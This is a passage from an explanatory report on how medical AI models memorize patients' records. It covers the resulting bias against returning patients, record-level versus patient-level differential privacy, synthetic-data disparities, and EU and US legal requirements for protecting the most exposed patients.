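Here $u$ and $u'$ are predictions from models trained with the patient's older records, $v$ and $v'$ are predictions from models trained without them, and each bar is an average over all pairs. Suppose half of the models trained with the records predict a 20% chance of a heart attack and half predict 30%, while half of those trained without them predict 60% and half predict 70%. The average distance between the two sets of predictions is 0.40 and the average distance within each is 0.05, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.70. The energy distance would be zero if the two sets had the same distribution of predictions. When the researchers sorted the models into two sets at random,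 the test flagged no records in any dataset.

### How far the predictions moved

In every dataset, training on a patient's older records caused statistically significant changes in the predictions for a substantial share of later records. Most changes were small, but for some later records the average predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points. The test compared 100 models trained with the older records to 100 trained without them, so it can detect shifts too small to matter to a doctor. The share of affected records is therefore a weak measure of harm.

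The effect generally became rarer and weaker as more time passed between a patient's last training record and the new one. In HEEDB, whose heart traces run from the 1980s to 2025, the researchers still found significant changes after gaps of more than 25 years. Few patients had such long histories, so the data for these gaps are limited.

On the emergency records, they compared three kinds of model that were almost equally accurate:

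| Model | Diagnostic AUC | Older records affected | Later records affected | Largest shift on a later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.834 | 93.53% | 2.25% (1,469 of 65,402) | 16.7 points |
| Neural network, 3.8 million parameters | 0.834 | 3.61% | 0.12% (83) | 10.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.77% | 0.04% (25) | 1.2 points |

The random forest affected about 18 times as many later records as the neural network and was no more accurate. This may be because each of its trees sorts patients into small groups and bases its prediction on the training records in the group. A group could contain as few as four records, so one patient could have a large influence on the prediction. A hospital using such a forest could avoid most of the effect by switching to the neural network, at least on data like these.

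In an earlier workshop paper, *Memorisation Bias*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2025) enlarged a network for eye scans from 1.5 to 80 million parameters. The larger models were more accurate, but memorization affected substantially more returning patients.

### Missed new conditions

A change in the predicted probability harms a patient only if it changes a decision. If a hospital acts on any probability above 50%, a fall from 90% to 80% doesn't change the decision, but a fall from 60% to 40% leads to a missed diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for each condition and measured sensitivity, the share of cases the model detects, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears.

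Models trained on a patient's older records had significantly lower sensitivity for new conditions than models trained without those records. When the patient's status had not changed, the models trained on the older records had higher sensitivity and specificity. This pattern is consistent with those models leaning towards the old diagnosis. The comparison covered only later records on which the researchers had already detected memorization, so the loss of sensitivity does not apply to returning patients in general.

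The accuracy gained through memorization is of little use to a doctor, who can usually find an old diagnosis in the patient's chart. It can also hide the errors that memorization causes. Suppose a trial follows 1,000 returning patients, of whom 950 have unchanged health and 50 have a new condition. If memorization corrects ten predictions for the unchanged patients and causes five missed diagnoses among those with a new condition, overall accuracy rises by half a percentage point while sensitivity to new conditions falls by ten points. Knolle and colleagues warn that a trial could reach the wrong conclusion about patients who contributed data unless it analyses new conditions separately.

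### Several records from one patient

Differential privacy should reduce memorization bias, but DP-SGD with a record-level guarantee adds only enough noise to hide a single record. Five heart traces from one person can change the model in nearly the same way, so their combined effect can be almost five times what the noise is meant to hide. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the example of a bank account number that appears in several of one person's messages, which a model may memorize despite a record-level guarantee.

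*Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) gives the standard conversion. If a record-level guarantee is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$, a person with $C$ records has the guarantee

$$\left(C\varepsilon,\ \frac{e^{C\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\right)$$

so delta grows as well as epsilon, and much faster. The table applies this to the strongest record-level setting that Knolle and colleagues used on MIMIC-ECG, with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ of about two in a million. The last column assumes that models trained without the patient would give a new heart attack an average probability of 60%, and shows how far the guarantee would allow that average to fall in models trained with the patient.

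| Training records from the patient | Patient's epsilon | Patient's delta | Lowest average probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000002 | 22% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00002 | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.4% |
| 14 | 14 | Above 1 | No limit |

The older part of MIMIC-ECG has about three records per patient. These are worst cases, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that converting a finished record-level guarantee in this way generally gives a loose limit.

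The difference mattered in the experiments. Knolle and colleagues trained private models on both collections of heart traces at epsilons of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, using a smaller network of 1.9 million parameters to save computing time. Even at $\varepsilon=1$, memorization under record-level guarantees significantly changed predictions for a substantial share of later records. At the weakest privacy settings, some changes exceeded 40 percentage points. This fits their earlier audit, in which they found that some patients were more exposed than the record-level guarantee implied.

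With patient-level guarantees, they found no affected later records in HEEDB at any epsilon. In MIMIC-ECG they found none at epsilons of 1, 10 or 100, and two at 1,000. An epsilon of 1,000 gives practically no formal protection, so the guarantee cannot explain why so few later records were affected at that setting. Memorization there significantly affected 74,070 older records, but the effects almost never carried over to later ones.

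Part of the explanation may be that the researchers implemented the patient-level guarantee by keeping only each patient's most recent training record. A model that trains on several records from the same person can learn features the records share, which are likely to reappear in the next one. With a single record, the model may instead memorize details that do not recur. If this is right, keeping one record per patient would reduce memorization bias even without strong noise, though it would not stop a membership attack on the remaining record.

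This choice also discarded about 70% of the training data. MIMIC-ECG shrank from 475,512 records to 146,332, and HEEDB from about 6.1 million to 1.8 million. Some of the drop in diagnostic accuracy therefore came from the missing data rather than the noise. Knolle and colleagues also tuned their settings only at $\varepsilon=100$, so their results probably overstate how much patient-level privacy reduces accuracy.

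A developer could keep more of the data by treating all of a patient's records as one training example. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* describes averaging the loss over all of a person's records, so that clipping limits their total influence on each update. The privacy guarantee is still weaker for a patient who appears in the database under two identifiers, and a close relative's similar records may also reveal something about the patient.

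### Finding the affected patients

The simplest protection would be not to use the model on patients whose records it was trained on, but nobody may know who they are. Most jurisdictions treat model training as a secondary use of health data, usually allowed under broad consent or a waiver, so patients rarely learn that a particular model used their records. De-identification is meant to protect patients from exposure, but by removing names it also makes it harder for the developer and the hospital to identify these patients and protect them from wrong predictions.

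Knolle and colleagues consider ways to avoid this problem, but all have drawbacks. The people who assembled the dataset could tell hospitals which patients to exclude, but this would reveal membership, which is what an attacker wants to learn. A hospital could instead run a membership inference attack on its own patients to find those whose records the model memorized. This would take a lot of computing, and any patient the attack missed would stay unprotected.

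For X-rays, a hospital could also compare a returning patient's new image with the training images, using a network like that of Packhäuser and colleagues. Their best network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people. With one training X-ray from each of 60,000 patients, that rate would produce about 1,000 false matches for every new patient. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false matches but miss more of the true ones. The comparison would also undo the de-identification, and the hospital would need access to the training images.

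Excluding patients whose records trained the model also becomes less practical as datasets grow. If the training data covered nearly everyone in a region, the model could be used on almost nobody there. Even with a smaller dataset, the patients who contributed their records could not benefit from the model.

### Whether rare patients are at greater risk

The study shows that the effect exists and its direction, but not how many patients it would harm. It simulated deployment, with no doctor to catch a model's mistakes, and the number of missed diagnoses was modest. The test records were also deliberately chosen to have more new conditions than usual. The study covered only classifiers, so the effect on generative models is still unknown.

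They did not compare patient groups either, so nobody knows whether people with rare conditions are hit hardest. They might be, because models memorize unusual records most strongly, and someone with a rare chronic disease may have many similar records. However, such a disease usually persists, so a model that leaned towards the old diagnosis would often be correct. The risk of a wrong prediction would be greatest when the patient develops a different condition, such as a tumour in lungs that already look unusual.

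Researchers could begin to test this by comparing the shifts in predictions across groups of different sizes, using the models that Knolle and colleagues have already trained. Measuring missed diagnoses would be harder, because few patients in a small group will return with a new condition.

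## Choosing protections for medical and other sensitive uses

A hospital that trains a model on patients' records usually wants it to hide whose records were used, diagnose rare conditions accurately and work equally well for every group. No method fully achieves all three, so the hospital has to compromise on at least one. Under a strict privacy guarantee, a model usually can't learn a diagnosis that only one patient's record supports, so making accuracy equal would require making predictions worse for everyone else.

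A medical model mostly benefits later patients, the hospital and the company that sells it. The privacy risk falls on the people whose records trained it, especially a few whom nobody has identified, and they rarely have a say in how their data is protected. The developer normally chooses epsilon and has a reason to prefer a large value, because buyers notice accuracy and seldom notice a loss of privacy. Often no epsilon is set at all, because hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy, according to Moritz Knolle in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

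### What each protection does for the most exposed person

The table compares the main options by what they do for the patient whom an attacker could most easily detect.

| Protection | Effect on the most exposed person | Effect on accuracy for rare patients |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names | None on membership attacks | None |
| Federated learning | None on attacks on the finished model | Can help, by adding patients from other hospitals |
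| Restricting who can query the model | Strong while the restriction holds | None where doctors have access, total loss elsewhere |
| Returning a diagnosis without a probability | Small | None, but doctors get less information |
| Smaller model or shorter training | Often large, but without a guarantee | From none to severe |
| Synthetic data without DP | None if the generator copies the record | Often poor, because generators can drop rare features |
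| Patient-level DP | Limits every attack, more strictly at smaller epsilon | Often the largest loss |

Removing names does not prevent a membership attack, because the attack doesn't use them. The attacker already has the target's record and compares it with the model's answers. Removing names is still worthwhile in case somebody steals the training data, although Knolle and colleagues note that replacing names with codes often fails to prevent re-identification in large, detailed datasets.

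In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own records and shares only changes to the model's parameters. This avoids a central store of records that a thief could copy. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Søgaard, Ballantyne and Pauwels, 2025) describes it as a promising answer to patient privacy concerns and also examines its ethical risks. But the finished model still depends on every hospital's patients, so anyone who can query it can run the same attack. The other participants may also see the parameter changes during training, and Knolle and colleagues count attackers with that access among the more dangerous ones.

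Federated learning can still help rare patients indirectly. If ten hospitals each have one patient with a condition and can't pool their records, a shared model can learn from all ten. To be accurate, that model has to retain much less about each patient than a model trained on only one of them would.

Restricting access works if it keeps potential attackers out. Limiting the number of queries does little, because one query about the target can be enough. Requiring staff to log in and recording who asked what is more useful, but insiders and thieves remain a threat. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) lists rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people who might try to identify someone. Once a copy of the model leaks, the hospital can't restrict access to it.

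Showing only a model's diagnosis and hiding its probabilities protects moderately exposed patients better than highly exposed ones. If the model gives the right diagnosis whether or not it trained on a patient's record, an attacker can no longer see how training changed its confidence. If the model is usually right only after training on the record, the diagnosis alone still gives the attacker most of the information needed to tell whether the record was used.

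Using a smaller model or training for less time can be an easy way to reduce privacy risk. In Askari and Golnari's tests, shorter training removed most of the high exposure from a large classifier with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Knolle and colleagues recommend that developers consider carefully whether they need the extra performance of a larger model. Developers should also check accuracy on rare conditions separately, because the average can hide a loss on them.

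Patient-level differential privacy is the only option in the table that limits the risk without requiring anyone to identify the exposed patient or predict the attack. Hospitals can combine it with the other protections, and doing so matters most when the dataset is too small for a strong guarantee.

### Synthetic data and unequal accuracy

Hospitals and banks sometimes release artificial records in place of real ones. Without differential privacy, the model that generates them can reproduce a real person's record, as has happened with many chest X-rays. If the generator is trained with differential privacy, the same guarantee covers the artificial records and any model later trained on them. The resulting loss of accuracy also affects everyone who uses those records, and accuracy may drop more for some groups than for others.

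In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) measured these losses outside medicine. They used nearly 490,000 US census survey records of white and black people in five states, with about ten white people for every black person. The task was to predict income level, which is similar to something lenders want to know about applicants.

The tested generators learn a network of relationships between attributes, such as education and occupation, and then draw new records from it. The table shows results for AIM, the most accurate of these. The distance is roughly the percentage of artificial records that would have to change to match the real ones, averaged over pairs of attributes. The AUC loss, in hundredths, shows how much worse an income classifier did on real people when trained on artificial records instead of real ones. Ranges cover the results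 for men and women.

| Generator | Distance, white people | Distance, black people | AUC loss, white people | AUC loss, black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody, no DP | 3.2–3.5 | 11.2–12.0 | 0.7–1.1 | 1.3–1.5 |
| One for everybody, $\varepsilon=10$ | 2.0–2.1 | 8.1–8.2 | 0.8–1.1 | 1.3–1.4 |
| One for everybody, $\varepsilon=1$ | 2.9–3.0 | 8.6–8.8 | 1.2–1.6 | 1.9–2.0 |
| One per group, $\varepsilon=10$ | 1.4 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1.2 |
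| One per group, $\varepsilon=1$ | 2.6–2.8 | 8.1–8.5 | 1.4–1.6 | 2.6–2.7 |

Even without differential privacy, the artificial records were three to four times further from the real ones for black people, so noise can't be the only cause of the gap. The researchers built the non-private version of AIM themselves, which may explain why it did worse than the private version at $\varepsilon=10$.

To look for other causes, the researchers created artificial populations of 40,000 people with six yes-or-no attributes. Cutting one group's share from half to a tenth made the synthetic records less faithful for that group with nearly every generator. The records were also less faithful for groups whose attributes were related in ways too complicated for the generator to represent. The two effects added up, and privacy noise tended to worsen the results for the smaller group.

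Training a separate generator for each group nearly halved the distance for black people at $\varepsilon=10$. This did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each person's record was used to train only one generator. But at $\varepsilon=1$, separate generators increased the AUC loss for black people, because each generator had only its own group's records to offset the noise. Black men and black women were separate groups, each with roughly 18,000 training records. A group of patients with a rare disease would be far smaller, so separate generators would probably fail there even with a weaker guarantee.

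The choice of generator mattered more than epsilon. With MST, a simpler method, the classifier's AUC loss was between 0.08 and 0.10 for all four groups at $\varepsilon=1$, and using separate generators raised it to 0.17 for black men. A lender would need to compare the losses for each group before using such data. The lender would also have to consider that membership in a dataset reveals little if it covers all customers, but reveals a default if it covers only people who failed to repay a loan.

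### A model for a screening population

Suppose a national breast screening programme invites every woman between 50 and 69 and trains a model on mammograms from one million women. A successful attack reveals that a woman attended screening, but Ben Glocker, one of the researchers on the clinical audit, says in an article by Ntumba for Imperial College London that membership in a broad population may reveal little. However, a 35-year-old may be in the programme only because she has a high inherited risk of cancer, and her membership would then reveal something sensitive about her and her relatives.

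The model's users would be radiologists in the programme, so the hospital could require a login. If the company also sells the model abroad, thousands of people might be able to query it, but most would learn little by attacking it.

A loss of accuracy would matter much more. If the programme screens one million women a year and six in every thousand have cancer, a fall of one percentage point in the share of cancers detected means 60 more missed cancers a year, unless radiologists catch them. That is a strong reason to test the effect of a very small epsilon before choosing it.

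Fortunately, a large dataset makes privacy cheaper. In DP-SGD, the noise in the average update has a standard deviation in each coordinate of

$$\frac{\sigma C}{qn}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients (each counted as one record here), $q$ is the share of them in each batch, $C$ is the clipping limit and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. For the same epsilon, delta, number of steps and $q$, one million patients give about 3,300 times less noise than 300 patients.

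A moderate patient-level epsilon therefore seems reasonable for this model if tests show little loss in performance on the rarer cancers. It would also help women who return for screening, because a model that memorized a woman's earlier healthy mammograms may be slower to recognize a new cancer. If the loss on rare cancers is large, the hospital has a good case for weakening the privacy protection and either leaving out the youngest and most unusual contributors or asking for their consent separately.

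### A model for one rare disease

Suppose a registry in a country of 80 million trains a model on 300 patients with one rare disease. The model uses routine blood tests to predict who will respond to a treatment. Learning that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis, which a routine blood test might not. Knolle told Physics World that the privacy risk grows as the training cohort becomes more specific.

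The privacy risk depends heavily on who can query the model. The attack in the earlier worked example catches 46% of members and wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand. If an attacker ran it on random people, only about one in 600 positive results would be correct, because so few people are in the registry. But if an insurer already thought there was a 10% chance that an applicant was in it, perhaps because the applicant travels to a specialist clinic, a positive result would be correct 98% of the time. The false-alarm rate could be different for people without the disease, but the calculation shows that the danger is mainly to people who already attract suspicion.

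Losing accuracy would also be serious, because every patient who uses this model has the rare disease. If doctors diagnose 100 new patients a year and the model's correct predictions fall from 80 to 55, 25 more patients a year get a wrong prediction, and their doctors may have little other evidence. With only 300 contributors, a neural network trained from scratch with a strong patient-level privacy guarantee could easily perform that badly or worse.

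Restricting access is the best first protection here. If only the specialist centres that treat these patients can use the model, most of its users already know who has the disease. Doctors elsewhere could send a new patient's results to a centre and get back a recommendation. The registry could also use a model with few parameters and look for more patients abroad, which improves both privacy and accuracy.

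A public website would need a stronger safeguard. With a patient-level guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible delta, the insurer's suspicion could rise from 10% to at most 23%. If a model with that guarantee predicts no better than doctors do on their own, the registry should not publish it. Publishing a more accurate model without the guarantee would expose all 300 people to anyone with a copy of their blood results.

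### What the rules require

US law focuses on the records. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets a hospital share patients' data freely once it has de-identified the data in one of two ways. The hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and exact dates, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

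The list of identifiers gives unusual people some protection. Ages of 90 and over go into a single category, and the hospital must hide even the first three digits of a postcode if 20,000 or fewer people live in the area they cover. The list has no specific rule for rare diagnoses, although its last item, any other unique characteristic, might cover some. The expert must consider the risk of identifying an individual, but the rule sets no numerical limit and does not specify whether the expert should report the average risk or the highest. Neither method tests what a model trained on the records reveals.

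EU law comes closer to protecting the most exposed person. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to argue that their models are anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that regulators should decide this case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough. Regulators should also consider how unique the training records are and who can access the model, since a public model faces more kinds of attacker than an internal one.

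The EDPB's opinion lists differential privacy among the methods that can support a claim of anonymity, and membership inference among the attacks that developers should test. It does not require them to report the results for each person. A developer could therefore submit a pooled attack AUC close to 0.5, even though Knolle and colleagues found such values in datasets with highly exposed patients. The regulator should not accept that result as evidence about "any data subject". The EDPB also warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested.

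A model that fails this test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it, so the developer needs a legal basis for using it and has to respect patients' rights. The opinion does not cover the stricter rules for health data, which a hospital must check separately.

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 apply the same principle to datasets. A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying any person in it is insignificant, though some people may be better protected than others. Otherwise the whole dataset counts as personal data, unless its holder handles the identifiable part separately. Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, as an insurer would after a successful attack.

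The draft also cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, and it treats a contract that forbids identification as a supplement to technical measures. It recommends rechecking the risk periodically because attacks improve. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

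Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about the quality of training data. It requires providers of high-risk systems to use suitably representative data and to look for and correct biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. A developer could meet these requirements and still leave some patients highly exposed. But privacy is a fundamental right, so a lawyer might argue that much greater exposure for one group is a bias the developer must correct. Nobody has tested that argument, and the duties do not apply yet.

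*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second.

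The amendment also extends a rule that lets developers use sensitive data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The rule now covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as the developers and users of other AI systems. Hospitals could rely on it to measure accuracy for each group, and some fairness methods for private training need group labels. It is unclear whether the rule also covers audits of privacy risk by group.

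NIST's Special Publication 800-226, finished in 2025, helps readers evaluate claims about differential privacy. A differential privacy guarantee applies to every person or record it covers, so the guidance concerns the worst case. It tells evaluators to check the privacy unit as well as epsilon. This would catch a developer who advertises a record-level guarantee for patients with many records. It also warns that noise can reduce accuracy more for small groups. But the guidance is voluntary, sets no maximum epsilon, and can't help patients whose hospital makes no privacy claim.

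None of these rules requires developers to publish the risk to the most exposed patient. The researchers quoted by TUM want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing new models.

### Consent and withdrawal

Patients often do not know that a hospital has used their records for AI, so they can't know that some patients face more risk than others. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (Tian and Ning, 2026) describes how a London hospital trust gave about 1.6 million patient records to Google DeepMind for an app to detect acute kidney injury. The UK privacy regulator found that the trust had not adequately informed the patients. In a US case, the University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google years of de-identified records, and a court dismissed a patient's claim because it didn't show a sufficiently concrete harm.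 A victim of a membership attack could also have difficulty showing such harm.

Explaining unequal risk to contributors is harder than telling them that their data will train a model. A hospital can't tell each patient their exact risk in advance, because it depends on the finished model and on who else is in the data. The hospital could still say that people with unusual records may be easier to detect, and that it will test for this before releasing the model. Tian and Ning propose tiered consent, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data and riskier uses, and dynamic consent, which lets people change their decision over time. The strictest tier would suit a rare disease registry.

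Withdrawing consent gives a patient limited protection once a model has been trained. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, point out that deleting a person's record from the training data does not change a model that has already trained on it. They give the example of Clearview AI, whose face recognition product stayed in use despite fines in Europe and many people's efforts to have their faces removed. A consent form that offers withdrawal should therefore state whether and when the developer will retrain the model.

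Honest warnings could also lead the most exposed people to leave. Knolle and colleagues describe a possible vicious cycle in which minority groups, for whom models are often less accurate, lose trust and contribute less data, so that later models work even worse for them. *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (2026) makes the broader point that medicine depends on trust between patients and providers, which privacy violations would undermine. The audit did not measure patients' willingness to contribute data, so the cycle is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

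If patients withdrew their records, the privacy of those who remained could suffer considerably. Suppose that ten patients in a dataset share a rare condition and four withdraw before training. In the theory of Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, the amount an accurate model must retain about each patient grows with the inverse square of the number who share the condition, so it would almost triple for the remaining six. As with the deletion of exposed records, other people's decisions would increase the risk to those who stay.

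Keeping quiet about the risk to prevent withdrawals would be a poor solution. It would take the choice away from the people who bear the risk, and a later leak could damage trust much more than a warning would. Patient-level differential privacy would be a better option for the hospital, because each person's privacy guarantee stays the same however many similar patients leave. The model would still become less accurate for that group as patients leave, and only more contributors can repair that.
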